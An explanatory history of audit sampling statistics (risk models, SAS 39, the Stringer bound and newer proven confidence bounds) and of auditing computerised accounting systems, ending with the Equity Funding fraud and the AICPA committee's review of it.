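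Kinney's account suggests two reasons the Board kept the simple version. In Kinney's experience, firms with highly structured audit methods generally voted for structured standards, while firms with the least structured methods regularly voted against them. Members also wanted text that read well. Kinney concluded that complicated formulas "will not receive Board support". Kinney had heard of a firm that rejected the formula because its samples were too large, but never of a critic who rejected it because they were too small, so the auditors who avoided the formula were probably not doing more testing.

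### Errors that slip past every check

Multiplying the risks raises another problem, because it suggests that they are independent. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), researchers and practitioners criticised the model for this, and many of them thought the risks were linked. Ignoring the link can bias the estimate of audit risk.

Suppose a company's controls miss half of all material errors and the auditor's tests also miss half. If the failures are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both. But if the controls and the tests miss the same errors, half get past both, and multiplying the two rates understates the risk by a factor of two. Such overlap is likely with forged documents, because a good forgery that fools the clerk who approves a payment will often fool the auditor who inspects the same paper, as at McKesson & Robbins.

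Multiplying the risks gives the right answer even when they are not independent, as long as each factor is the chance of missing the errors that all the earlier checks missed. The PCAOB appendix defines TD this way, as the risk "given that" the misstatement has already escaped the controls and the analytical procedures, although it also calls the factors "independent risks". In the example, the tests would miss 100 percent of the errors that got past the controls, and an auditor who used that figure would get the correct total of one half. Such figures are hard to assess. The Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) likewise warned that the model gives proper results only if auditors consider the components in relation to each other.

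Kinney thought auditors could not separate the risk that a material error would occur from the risk that the company's controls would miss it. He compared the problem with controlling guns at Kansas City's airport. A security worker might estimate how many departing planes have a gun on board, but could not say how many passengers would bring guns if there were no controls, because he had never seen the airport without them. Passengers also behave differently because they expect a search, so the two risks are not independent. Kinney preferred a single assessment of the chance that an error would occur and get past the controls, which SAS 47 allowed as an alternative.

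The formula also leaves out most nonsampling risk. Stringer's table excluded it, and a footnote to the PCAOB appendix assumes the firm's quality controls make it negligible. The formula may still be accurate enough for an honest company with ordinary bookkeeping errors. But at McKesson & Robbins, an auditor using it could have reported a very low audit risk for receivables that did not exist.

### One standard for all samples

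SAP 54's figures for precision and reliability applied only to statistical samples. An auditor who thought 59 payments too many could choose 20 by judgement, and no published figure would show that this was too few. Briner (1982), in *Audit Sampling*, noted how little the authoritative literature contained on either statistical or judgemental sampling, although auditors most commonly chose samples by judgement.

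The Auditing Standards Board closed much of this gap in June 1981 with SAS 39, which covered both statistical and nonstatistical sampling. The Board originally set it to take effect for audits of periods ending on or after 25 June 1982, then postponed it by a year. With either approach, auditors now had to decide how large an error they could tolerate and what risk of missing it they could accept. They had to select the sample so that every item had an opportunity to be picked, then project the errors they found to the whole population.

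Projection matters because small errors in a sample can imply large ones in the account. In Briner's example, receivables total $100,000 and the auditor can tolerate an error of $10,000. A sample covering a fifth of the balance contains overstatements of $1,500. Dividing $1,500 by one fifth gives a projected overstatement of $7,500 for the whole account, so the auditor has to consider whether the true figure might exceed $10,000.

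SAS 39 also replaced much of the statistical vocabulary. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide to the new standard, explained that plain terms suited a rule covering both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and that auditors had used "precision" and "reliability" with different meanings. Ninety percent reliability became a 10 percent sampling risk. Precision became the "tolerable error" in planning a sample and the "allowance for sampling risk" in evaluating one.

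For substantive tests, SAS 39 distinguished the risk of incorrect acceptance, the chance of passing an account that is materially wrong, from the risk of incorrect rejection, the chance of failing one that is sound. Auditors had to plan for incorrect acceptance but could treat incorrect rejection mainly as a matter of cost, because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account will ordinarily do more work and discover the mistake. After a wrong acceptance, the auditor stops looking, so no further work reveals the mistake.

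For tests of controls, the standard gave one sample size as an example. If the tolerable deviation rate is 5 percent and the auditor finds no deviations among 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. Kinney explained that the Board chose 60 to show nonstatistical samplers that a test of controls needs far more than 5 or 10 items, even when none of them has a deviation. If the true deviation rate is 5 percent, a sample of 10 items will contain no deviations about 60 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 will contain none about 5 percent of the time. Kinney said the figure was never meant to be a standard, but thought that if auditors had taken it as one, their samples had probably grown.

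The same passage, which is still in the PCAOB standard, treats two or more deviations in a sample of 60 as a sign that the risk may be too high, but it does not mention exactly one. If the true deviation rate is 5 percent, a sample of 60 will contain one deviation or none about 19 percent of the time. An auditor who accepts the control after finding one deviation is therefore using a much looser test than the one in the example, which is based on a 5 percent risk.

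SAS 39 did not require auditors who used nonstatistical sampling to calculate anything. The AICPA's 1983 guide stated that they need not compare their sample with a statistical one, but that there was no conceptual reason to expect a nonstatistical sample to give more assurance than a well-designed statistical sample of the same size. Kinney went further and read SAS 39 as clearly ruling out the use of a smaller nonstatistical sample to achieve the same effectiveness.

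Standard-setters later explicitly tied the size of nonstatistical samples to that of statistical ones. Christensen and colleagues quote the AICPA's wording as of 2011, which calls for a nonstatistical sample "comparable" in size to an efficient statistical one with the same inputs. The PCAOB's *AU Section 350*, the version of its sampling standard in force until the end of 2016, uses "comparable to, or larger than", and the current version repeats this. The PCAOB reasons that the same factors should affect sample size in the same way under either approach.

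A nonstatistical sample "ordinarily will be" comparable in size to a statistical one if the auditor applies the method properly. This wording describes an expected result and uses none of the PCAOB's verbs for a duty. The auditor also chooses the inputs. An auditor who can justify a tolerable deviation rate of 10 percent and a risk of 10 percent needs only 22 items with no deviations, and a nonstatistical sample of 22 would be comparable.

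### What the firms did

A survey by Christensen and colleagues, published in 2015, covered the four largest audit firms and two other international firms. Three of the six used statistical methods for tests of controls. Four emphasised statistical methods for tests of details, most often monetary-unit sampling, in which larger items have a greater chance of selection. The firms with nonstatistical methods had designed their guidance to produce similar sample sizes, so sample size depended less on the choice of method than on the inputs.

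In tests of controls, most firms wanted 90 to 95 percent confidence, planned for no deviations and tolerated a deviation rate of 5 to 10 percent. The resulting samples range from 22 to 59 items. More than thirty years after SAS 39, its example sample of 60 was close to the upper end of what large firms planned. One firm went as low as 60 percent confidence with a 10 percent tolerable rate, which requires only nine items, provided none shows a deviation. The researchers suggested that confidence below 90 percent could apply to audits that do not include an opinion on the company's controls.

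The firms differed more on tests of details. All six used about 95 percent confidence when the sample had to provide most of the evidence, as the 1972 draft had suggested. Their lowest confidence levels ranged from 30 to 63 percent. With no expected errors and all else equal, a sample at 63 percent would be nearly three times as large as one at 30 percent.

A sample at 30 percent confidence has a 70 percent chance of missing a misstatement just large enough to matter. With an audit risk of 5 percent, the formula permits such a sample only if the other evidence has already reduced the risk to about 7 percent. The firm reserved the 30 percent level for accounts with low inherent and control risk and effective analytical procedures. This follows the formula, but nearly all of the assurance then depends on the auditor's judgements, which Stringer's critics had worried about.

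These figures describe policies reported by the firms' national offices, not the samples that audit teams drew. The differences do not prove that some audits were weaker, because a firm with small samples may do more of other work. But they do show that the standards left much undecided. Sixty years earlier, eight accountants had looked at one company and proposed very different amounts of testing. By 2015 large firms shared a method for calculating sample sizes but still disagreed about the inputs. Firms generally used the same inputs for their public and private clients, which surprised the researchers because the legal and regulatory risks are so different.

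How auditors selected items to test was another weak point. Many still choose items haphazardly, picking them without a system while trying not to favour any. The PCAOB standard accepts this as a way to get a representative sample for substantive tests. Its paragraph on tests of controls gives random-based selection as one possible method and mentions no others. Five of the six firms allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when auditors used it. All six allowed it in tests of details, and three of them required a larger sample.

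The AICPA's 2012 sampling guide suggested that firms requiring larger samples for haphazard selection add 10 to 50 percent. This is an odd remedy, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but if auditors are drawn to certain entries in a list, their additional picks will tend to have the same bias. Christensen and colleagues cite research by Hall and others (2012) on how the properties of a listing can bias haphazard samples. They note that random selection is now straightforward with software such as Microsoft Excel, which removes most of the old argument about cost.

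Audit teams also had trouble with the projection step that SAS 39 had introduced. All six firms generally required it, but some let teams treat an error as an anomaly and leave it out. One firm prohibited this. At another, teams did so in fewer than half of the substantive tests that used sampling, without having to consult anyone outside the team. A respondent said teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small in the sample, the mistake Briner warned against with the $1,500 example. PCAOB inspectors had reported similar difficulties in their review of inspections from 2004 to 2007.

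Inspections seem to have changed the firms' samples in at least one area, revenue. The PCAOB criticised how auditors sampled revenue and issued a practice alert about this in 2014. Many firms may previously have relied partly on analytical procedures for revenue, but most firms in the survey now also tested samples of individual transactions. One firm required its auditors to test at least 25 items on every audit under PCAOB standards, although the PCAOB's sampling standard does not set this minimum.

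## How did auditors learn which statistical methods could be trusted?

Besides choosing a sample size, an auditor has to turn the errors found in the sample into an estimate for the whole account, with a margin of error that is right as often as stated. In 1963 Kenneth Stringer of Haskins & Sells told a meeting of the American Statistical Association that the usual formulas could not do this for accounts with few errors. According to the 1988 survey of statistical auditing from the National Academies Press, statisticians first heard of the problem in his talk.

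Errors in accounts are often rare. In 1981 John Neter and two colleagues studied 55 audits of receivables. Half had error rates of 2.4 percent or less, and a quarter had rates of 0.4 percent or less. An accounting firm had supplied these cases because they contained many errors, so rates in ordinary audits were probably lower. At a rate of 0.4 percent, a random sample of 100 items contains no errors about two-thirds of the time. Inventories had a higher median error rate, 15.4 percent.

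### What the textbooks offered

Suppose Alder, the imaginary wholesaler, records $1,000,000 in receivables across 4,000 customer accounts, an average of $250 each. The auditor checks 100 accounts at random and finds all of them correct.

One textbook formula, the difference estimator, multiplies the average error in the sample by the number of accounts, 4,000, and calculates the margin from the spread of the errors. Here the average and the spread are both zero, so the formula gives a total error of zero with a margin of zero, even though only one account in forty was checked.

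Another formula, the mean-per-unit estimator, multiplies the average correct value by 4,000 and compares the result with the books. If the 100 accounts average $270, the estimate is $1,080,000, and Alder seems to have understated its receivables by $80,000 even though the auditor found nothing wrong. A different sample without errors would give a different estimate. Stringer objected that, for an auditor, "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

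The difference estimator is still unreliable when the sample contains only one or two errors, because it calculates its margin of error from them. *Statistical Methods in Auditing* (Swinamer, 1996) quotes the Canadian auditing writers Anderson and Teitlebaum, who argued that an auditor who treats two or three small errors as typical has assumed that the account contains no large ones, which is what the audit was supposed to establish.

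### Sampling dollars instead of accounts

Stringer's own plan was an early form of monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor treats Alder's balance as a million separate dollars and samples from them. Van Heerden published a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

The auditor lists Alder's accounts and keeps a running total of their recorded values. For a sample of 100 dollars, the interval is $1,000,000/100, or $10,000. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first 10,000, say the 3,700th, and then takes the 13,700th, the 23,700th and so on. The auditor checks the whole account that each selected dollar belongs to. An account of $5,000 has a 50 percent chance of selection and an account of $100 has a 1 percent chance. Accounts larger than $10,000 are certain to be selected, so the auditor sets them aside and checks all of them. Accounts recorded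 at zero can never be selected and need a separate test.

When an account is wrong, the auditor calculates its taint, which is the error as a share of the recorded value. If the ledger shows $500 and the customer owes $300, the taint is 40 percent, and the auditor treats the selected dollar as 40 percent false. Alder's total error is then $1,000,000 times the average taint of all its dollars. This method works for overstatements that never exceed the account's recorded value, but understatements need other methods.

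A clean sample now gives a sensible upper limit on the overstatement. If a share p of the dollars is wholly false, 100 random draws miss every false dollar with probability (1 − p)^100. This probability falls to 5 percent when p is 2.95 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that Alder has overstated its receivables by no more than $29,500. Auditors often use the Poisson approximation, which is slightly more cautious and gives $30,000. Every clean sample of 100 dollars gives the same limit, as Stringer wanted.

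No method can give a bound below $29,500 here without assuming something about the errors. If 2.9 percent of Alder's dollars were wholly false, a sample of 100 would still contain no false dollars 5.3 percent of the time. A method that gave a bound below $29,000 for every clean sample would be wrong each of those times, which is more often than 95 percent confidence allows.

Stringer's formula extends this to samples with errors. Let u(m) be the 95 percent upper limit on the share of dollars in error when the sample contains m errors, and order the taints from the largest, z1, to the smallest, zm. For a balance Y, the Stringer bound is

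Y × [u(0) + (u(1) − u(0))z1 + (u(2) − u(1))z2 + … + (u(m) − u(m − 1))zm]

With the Poisson limits that Swinamer reprints, a sample of 100 from a $1,000,000 balance gives these amounts:

| Errors in the sample | Upper limit if every error is total | Added by the latest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29,960 | – |
| 1 | $47,440 | $17,480 |
| 2 | $62,960 | $15,520 |
| 3 | $77,540 | $14,580 |

Suppose the auditor finds one error, the $500 account that should be $300. Its taint is 40 percent, so it adds 40 percent of $17,480, or about $7,000, and the bound rises to about $37,000. A second error with a taint of 10 percent would add 10 percent of $15,520 and bring the bound to about $38,500. The formula pairs the largest taint with the largest step, which is the cautious choice.

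The best single estimate of Alder's error after the first discovery is $4,000, because one of the 100 sampled dollars was 40 percent false. The other $33,000 in the $37,000 upper limit allows for errors that the sample may have missed. An auditor who can tolerate a misstatement of $35,000 would accept the account after a clean sample but not after this one.

### Testing the textbook formulas

The AICPA and the accounting firm Touche Ross paid for a large test of the textbook formulas, and the University of Minnesota supported the computing. Neter and Loebbecke published the results as *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (1975). The test was much larger than Honeywell's comparison of samples with full counts.

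Neter and Loebbecke started with four real sets of accounts. They kept the recorded values and planted errors in them, modelled on errors that auditors had found, at rates from 0.5 to 30 percent. They therefore knew the true total in every case. From each population they drew 600 random samples of 100 items, calculated an interval from each sample and counted how many intervals contained the truth. The stated confidence was 95.4 percent, so about 572 of the 600 should have succeeded. The difference estimator achieved these percentages, as Swinamer reports them:

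| Population | 0.5% of items in error | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company, receivables | 30.5 | 37.3 | 96.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| Medium-size manufacturer, inventory | 31.2 | 41.8 | 82.3 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| Medium-size manufacturer, receivables | 23.3 | 36.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 90.8 |
| Large manufacturer, receivables | 21.2 | 30.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 74.8 |

At an error rate of 0.5 percent, about 61 percent of samples contain no errors. For those samples, the difference estimator gives an interval of zero width that misses the true value, so its intervals could not have contained the true value much more than 39 percent of the time. The manufacturers' receivables contained only overstatements, and for them the intervals contained the true value less often than the stated confidence level even when 30 percent of the items were wrong.

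Auditors who sampled dollars also needed a different way to calculate the bound. When Neter and Loebbecke selected items in proportion to their size but calculated an ordinary confidence interval, the interval contained the true total only 5.2 percent of the time for the medium-size manufacturer's receivables at the lowest error rate.

One textbook method did quite well. Neter and Loebbecke divided each population into 20 groups by recorded value, sampled more heavily where values varied most, and applied the mean-per-unit estimator to each group. The resulting confidence intervals contained the true value between 89.2 and 97.3 percent of the time. Grouping also cut the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, from 18–36 percent of the total to less than 1 percent when errors were rare. But different samples from the same books could still lead to different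 conclusions, even if none of them contained errors.

Neter and Loebbecke's study left out the Stringer bound. According to the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, Anderson and Leslie complained in 1975 that it had instead tested a related bound that was more cautious and less widely used. Neter and Loebbecke made their populations public, so other researchers could try more methods on the same data. Baker and Copeland found in 1979 that the stratified regression estimator, a more elaborate formula, was even less reliable at low error rates than those tested in the original study.

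Frost and Tamura (1987), whose results appear in the National Academies Press survey, looked at each end of a 95 percent interval separately. They assumed that all errors were overstatements and drew their sizes from an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The true error should fall beyond each end of the interval 2.5 percent of the time. With an error rate of 1 percent and a sample of 100, it exceeded the upper end 48.5 percent of the time and almost never fell below the lower end. It still exceeded the upper end 32.7 percent of the time with a sample of 200 and 14.4 percent of the time with a sample of 800.

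Most of the failures at 100 items come from samples that contain no errors. At a 1 percent error rate, 36.6 percent of samples are error-free, which accounts for about three quarters of the 48.5 percent failure rate. Almost every sample of 800 contains errors, and the failures there come from samples that contain only the smaller ones. This makes the estimate too low and, because small errors also vary less, the margin too narrow.

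These failures hurt auditors trying not to pass overstated assets. The US Internal Revenue Service also uses sampling, to estimate how much of a company's claimed expenses to disallow, but it wants to avoid charging too much. It therefore uses the lower end of the interval, where the ordinary formula is cautious, so the service collects less than it could justify. Researchers had studied that end far less.

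### A bound without a proof

Haskins & Sells had been using Stringer's plan for more than a decade when Neter and Loebbecke published. No one, including Stringer, had proved that his bound provided the stated 95 percent confidence. The proof was easy only if every taint was 100 percent, because the formula then reduces to the ordinary upper limit on a proportion. For partial taints, Stringer scaled down each step by the size of the taint, which seems reasonable but does not follow from any theorem. The National Academies Press survey found not even an intuitive explanation of the formula in the auditing literature.

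Auditors relied on simulations. Several teams drew repeated samples from Neter and Loebbecke's populations, and from artificial ones, and found that the Stringer bound covered the true error at least as often as its stated confidence level. Simulations also exposed problems with the difference estimator. These results were good evidence about populations like the ones tested, but they could not rule out failure in other populations. The real data also came from a few large accounting firms, and researchers had often chosen audits with many errors so that they would have something to study.

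The same simulations suggested that the bound was too cautious. Suppose Alder's auditor finds six errors, each with a taint of 10 percent. They project to $6,000, but the Stringer bound is about $38,800. Nearly $30,000 of this comes from the formula's first term, which treats any undiscovered errors as total fabrications even though all six known errors were small. An auditor who could tolerate up to $35,000 of error would have to draw a bigger sample or ask Alder to adjust its books. Either could cost Alder money, even though the account may have been acceptable.

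Fienberg, Neter and Leitch proposed a tighter bound in 1977. It sorts dollars into 101 classes, from wholly correct to wholly false, and searches for the mixture with the most error that still fits the sample. For one error with a taint of 25 percent in a sample of 100, their bound on a $1,000,000 balance is $29,900, against $33,800 for Stringer's. But the calculation grew so fast with the number of errors that they stopped at seven errors, even on a large IBM 370. This bound also had no proof of its true confidence level.

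Cox and Snell took a Bayesian approach in 1979, combining the sample with the auditor's prior expectations. In the survey's worked example, the auditor expects 10 percent of dollars to be in error and the average taint to be 40 percent. A clean sample of 100 then gives a bound of only $11,800. Most of the reduction comes from the assumed 40 percent, which a clean sample can't test because it contains no taints. Receivables often include a cluster of accounts with taints of 100 percent, for example because customers have paid and the company has not recorded the payments. If Alder's errors were mostly of that sort, $11,800 would be far too low.

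Simulation could not establish which alternative was best, because that depended on the population. Swinamer compared methods on real and artificial accounts and found that none was best overall. Some Bayesian bounds were reliable and tight for particular patterns of error, but the auditor would have to know the pattern before choosing the bound. Sample size was a problem whichever method the auditor chose. Duke, Neter and Leitch concluded in 1982 that decisions based on 100 observations tended to carry high sampling risks.

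The Stringer bound's weakness was less serious. When it misled auditors in these tests, it usually led them to doubt a sound account, and SAS 39 treated that mistake mainly as a matter of cost.

### The proof of a different bound

Pap and van Zuijlen showed in 1995 that the Stringer bound can fail at confidence levels below 50 percent, according to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021). The paper adds that the bound's coverage at higher levels was still unknown. No failure had turned up at 95 percent. But an auditor who calculated a Stringer bound at 30 percent confidence, the lowest level in the 2015 survey of large firms, would be relying on it in the range where it can fail.

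In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a different test, also without a full proof, that gives a bound for any quantity with a known minimum and maximum. Learned-Miller and Thomas rediscovered the bound in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) and proved it for a class of simple cases, including yes-or-no data. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues report in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) that Vlassis and Thomas proved the general case the same year. The bound holds for every sample size and pattern of errors, provided the draws are independent.

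Applied to Alder, the method starts with the 100 taints from the sample and adds an imaginary 101st dollar that is wholly false, to stand in for errors the sample might have missed. A computer then repeatedly gives the 101 dollars random weights that sum to one, with every possible set of weights equally likely, and calculates the weighted average taint. The bound is the value that 95 percent of these averages fall below.

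For a clean sample, the proven bound is $29,500, which no method can beat without further assumptions. For a sample with one error and a taint of 40 percent, it is about $34,400. The Stringer bound for that same sample, calculated with exact limits instead of the Poisson approximation, is $36,300, so the proven bound is tighter in this example.

Computing time is no longer an obstacle. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, gives an algorithm that finds a Gaffke interval in less than a millisecond without random draws. Abraham also calculated the exact coverage of nine kinds of interval for 3,321 populations with three possible data values. With samples of 30, the Gaffke interval contained the true mean at least 95.4 percent of the time. Coverage for Student's t, the usual textbook interval, fell as low as 31.4 percent, so the weakness Neter and Loebbecke found in 1975 is not limited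 to accounting data. Ming and colleagues proved that Gaffke's method can still be improved slightly, though they expect little practical gain.

The 2026 proof does not cover the Stringer bound. If someone showed that Stringer's figure is never lower than Gaffke's at 95 percent confidence, the guarantee would also apply to the older bound. The proof also does not strictly apply to an auditor who takes every 10,000th dollar from a list, because those draws are not independent. Drawing each dollar separately with a random number generator would make the draws independent.

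### Using predictions without relying on them

An auditor today may have software that reads invoices and receipts and predicts which transactions are wrong. Cox and Snell's approach would let these predictions lower the bound, but a bad prediction could then make the bound false. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a method in which a bad prediction makes the audit take longer but the guarantee still holds. They adapted the name and the idea from election audits.

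The auditor wants to know what fraction of the total recorded value is misstated, to within a chosen margin. People check transactions one at a time, and the method updates the range of plausible answers after each check. The auditor stops once the range is narrow enough.

The range comes from a set of imaginary bets. For each possible answer, say 3 percent, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the result of every check, at odds that would be fair if 3 percent were true. In the paper's notation, the gambler's wealth after check t is

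W(t) = W(t − 1) × [1 + λ(Z − μ)]

where Z is the result of the check, adjusted for the transaction's size and its chance of selection, μ is the average result to expect if 3 percent is true, and λ is the size of the bet. If 3 percent really is the answer, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. So when the gambler does reach $20, the auditor strikes 3 percent off the list. The 5 percent covers the whole audit, however many times the auditor looks at the range. With an ordinary 95 percent interval, an auditor who kept adding items until the result looked good would run a larger risk than the stated one.

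Predictions influence which transactions people check. Suppose an invoice makes up 1 percent of the recorded value, and the software flags it as suspicious, giving it a 4 percent chance of being checked next. If the invoice is wholly false, it counts as 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, when it is drawn. Over many draws it contributes 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 on average, which is its true share. Dividing by 0.04 cancels the software's influence on the average, whether or not the prediction was right, as long as every unchecked transaction has some chance of selection. Poor predictions make the results more erratic, so the range narrows more slowly and people have to check more transactions.

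Shekhar and colleagues also use predictions to adjust the results. Their method compares the predicted errors with the ones people find, and uses the comparison to set how much weight the predictions get. If the two are unrelated, the method gradually stops relying on the predictions. This matters because a model trained on some companies' records may do much worse on another's, and the auditor cannot know in advance how much worse.

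The guarantee covers only sampling risk, because the method takes the result of each human check as the truth.

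## When did auditors have to test the computer itself?

Sampling theory helps an auditor decide how many records to check, but it assumes the auditor can tell whether each record is right. That became harder once computers kept the books. With paper records, an auditor could follow a sale from the customer's order to the ledger by reading documents and questioning clerks. Many of the largest American companies had moved this work to computers by the late 1950s, and most medium-sized ones by the early 1960s, according to Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), a condensed version of the accounting firm's manual. A program now priced the order, checked the customer's credit and updated the balance, often without printing the steps in between.

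In March 1966 Robert Trueblood, who had chaired the sampling committee and was now president of the AICPA, appointed a task force on auditing companies that used computers. Stringer was a member. The chairman, Gordon Davis of the University of Minnesota, was mainly responsible for drafting its book, *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968). EDP, or electronic data processing, was the term then used for business computing. After almost 100 people in practice and industry had commented on the advice, the book offered it as a starting point for a consensus among experts.

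Davis divided the methods into auditing without the computer, using the computer to test the client's system, and using the computer to test the client's records. Auditors often call these auditing around, through and with the computer.

### Around, through and with

An auditor who works around the computer treats the program as a black box, as a diagram in Davis's book shows it. At Alder, the auditor might take 60 customer orders, work out by hand what each invoice should show, and compare the results with the printed invoices. Touche Ross considered this method cheap and easy to understand. It works well when the computer does clerical work and prints every step.

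Auditors had to test the computer itself when companies stopped printing the intermediate steps of its processing, or when there were too many transactions to check by hand. Checking a single invoice will reveal a program fault that affects every invoice, but a sample of 60 will usually miss a fault that affects one in 1,000.

Auditing through the computer means testing the program. Touche Ross found that reading the program's code was the method auditors used least. They had to know the programming language, any change to the program made the listing out of date, and the code did not show how the program behaved alongside the machine's other software. Most tests therefore involved running the program. Such a test does not work if the company normally uses a different version, and it does not detect false transactions that the program has processed correctly.

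An auditor who works with the computer uses software to read, total and search the company's files, so the results can be no more reliable than those files.

### Four techniques

Test data are made-up transactions with known correct results. Suppose Alder's program should refuse any order that takes a customer over its credit limit. The auditor reads the documentation and prepares one order that leaves a customer below the limit, one that brings it exactly to the limit, one that takes it a dollar over, and one with a customer number that does not exist. The auditor writes down what should happen to each order, runs them through Alder's program against a copy of the customer file, and compares the results with those predictions.

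This test shows how the program handles those conditions on that day. It does not cover conditions the auditor failed to think of, and Touche Ross warned that "what will go wrong is what is not expected". If a dishonest programmer had exempted one of Alder's 4,000 customers from the credit check, a test using 50 customers picked at random would include that customer only 1.25 percent of the time. The auditor also has to make sure that the program Alder supplied is the one it actually uses.

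The integrated test facility, or "mini-company", deals with this last problem by running the test in the live system. The auditor sets up an imaginary customer in Alder's files and submits orders for it along with the real ones. The regular programs process these orders, and the auditor compares the results with the expected ones. This tests the system as it currently operates, but someone has to keep the imaginary sales out of Alder's accounts, and a mistake could damage real records. Touche Ross also cautioned that the program might apply different logic to test entries than to live ones. A programmer who knew the imaginary customer's number could make sure its orders were always processed correctly.

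In parallel simulation, the auditor prepares a second program that follows the rules the company's program is supposed to follow. The auditor runs it on the same real transactions and files and investigates any differences in the output. The second program can cover whole days or weeks of transactions instead of a small sample. It would expose the exempted customer if that customer had placed an order over the limit during the period.

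Parallel simulation cannot show how the company's program would handle a situation that did not occur in the data. It also misses mistakes that both programs share. If the auditor misreads Alder's discount terms the same way Alder's programmer did, both programs will calculate the same wrong price. The comparison won't reveal an invented sale either, because both programs will process it the same way.

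In the late 1960s, firms developed generalised audit software, which made it easier for auditors to write their own programs. Before then, they had often relied on programmers, including the client's. The software turned instructions in auditing terms into a working program. Touche Ross used the first edition of the manual for its package, STRATA, to train auditors who had only 50 hours of instruction in STRATA and basic computing. An auditor at Alder could use such software to total the receivables file, list overdue balances, select a sample and print confirmation letters.

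Audit software could also test controls that left no record. A program that checks a credit limit may not record the check, whereas a clerk signs each order he approves. AICPA's *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977) suggested that auditors run their own program over a year's sales to find any that broke the credit policy. If there were none, either the credit check had worked or no customer had placed an order that broke the policy.

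The 1977 AICPA task force pointed out that auditors who ran tests on the client's computer depended on that computer's integrity. Audit software also could not establish that the customers in a file existed. Touche Ross, which had its own package, was generous in thinking that the only disadvantage was having to rewrite some of the software when the client's system changed.

### Equity Funding

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan, and use the loan to pay the first year's insurance premium. The customer hoped the shares would earn more than the loan cost. The company recorded the loan as an asset. The press questioned the company's accounts in March 1973, and it filed for bankruptcy on 4 April.

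The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes two separate frauds. From as early as 1964, staff added false amounts to customer loans and recorded matching commission income. By the end of 1972, $61 million of the loans, or 61 percent, did not exist.

From 1969 the company's insurance subsidiary also invented policies and reinsured them with other insurers, which paid to take over the risk in return for the later premiums. For an invented policy with a $100 premium, the subsidiary received about $80 in cash in the first year. The next year it had to send the reinsurers about $100, ignoring fees and cancellations, although no customer was paying the premium. Raising that $100 the same way took $125 of new invented premiums. By the end of 1972, $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on the books was fictitious.

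Staff made the main false journal entries by hand and used the computer to produce the supporting detail. For the 1972 audit, the auditors needed a list of individual loans that added up to the total in the ledger. Staff printed the genuine loans repeatedly until the sum was right, leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Every line could then be matched to a genuine loan file. If the auditors selected the same loan twice, staff showed them papers for another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged the papers. When the auditors wrote to borrowers, the letters for repeated loans went to employees and their friends, who replied as instructed.

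The company also claimed to hold $24 million of bonds at American National Bank in Chicago. The conspirators rented an office there under the name "American National Trust" and posted letters to it so that postal workers would get used to delivering the bank's mail to that address. They then gave the auditors a confirmation request with the false address. The request was several days late because the auditors had forgotten to post it, and the conspirators feared that the real bank had received it. When it came, an Equity Funding officer apparently signed and returned it. As at McKesson & Robbins, the supposedly independent evidence came from the people running the fraud.

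Running test data through Equity Funding's programs would not have exposed false entries that the programs processed correctly. The auditors could have exposed the false loans by running audit software on the original loan records. Staff had not changed the individual accounts to match the false total, so the genuine loans would have added up to about $39 million, while the ledger showed about $100 million.

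### Had the standards failed, or the auditors?

The AICPA committee concluded that the standards were adequate, apart from questions about confirming insurance policies and auditing deals between related companies. It said that customary procedures, "properly applied", would have given a reasonable degree of assurance of detecting the fraud. For the loans, those procedures included preparing a list under the auditor's control, with names and full account numbers, and reconciling it with the ledger. The committee thought auditors could have done this by hand. It called the case a "computer-assisted fraud" and recommended no new standards for computerised records.

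The committee had not established what the auditors did, so this was not a finding against them, although it sounds like one. Its instructions were to review the standards without assigning fault. Two of the five members, Arenberg and Holsen, objected to publishing the report while major lawsuits were under way. They feared that readers would infer from the lack of new recommendations that the audits had been deficient, and noted that nobody had discussed the report with the auditors. On 20 May 1975, a federal jury found three accountants involved with Equity Funding guilty. The verdict supports the view that auditors had failed, but it does not prove that the standards were good enough.

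The committee made a good case about the loans, since adding up the real accounts would have revealed a $61 million gap. Its case was weaker for assets whose outside evidence was forged or came from friendly parties. The committee conceded that customary procedures might have missed $23.8 million in claims on three foreign companies, about a sixth of the $143.4 million in fictitious or inflated assets. Equity Funding secretly controlled two of the companies, and its own bank supposedly held the third company's securities. For the bonds, the committee replied that checking the address on a confirmation was already customary.

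Others were less satisfied with customary practice. *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), published in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, reported on a study by the Institute of Internal Auditors and lamented that computer controls and audit procedures were not widely understood or practised. If this was also true of outside auditors, the committee was relying on many auditors to apply procedures to systems they did not understand.

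The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, an independent body that the AICPA had set up under former SEC chairman Manuel Cohen, also doubted some traditional methods. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) describes several cases in which outsiders ignored obvious errors in confirmation letters or gave false replies to help managers. One of Equity Funding's reinsurers had hired an auditor to examine the support for a limited number of policies, partly to detect fake ones, and the auditor found nothing wrong. The Commission attributed this to the narrow scope of the work, which excluded many related records.

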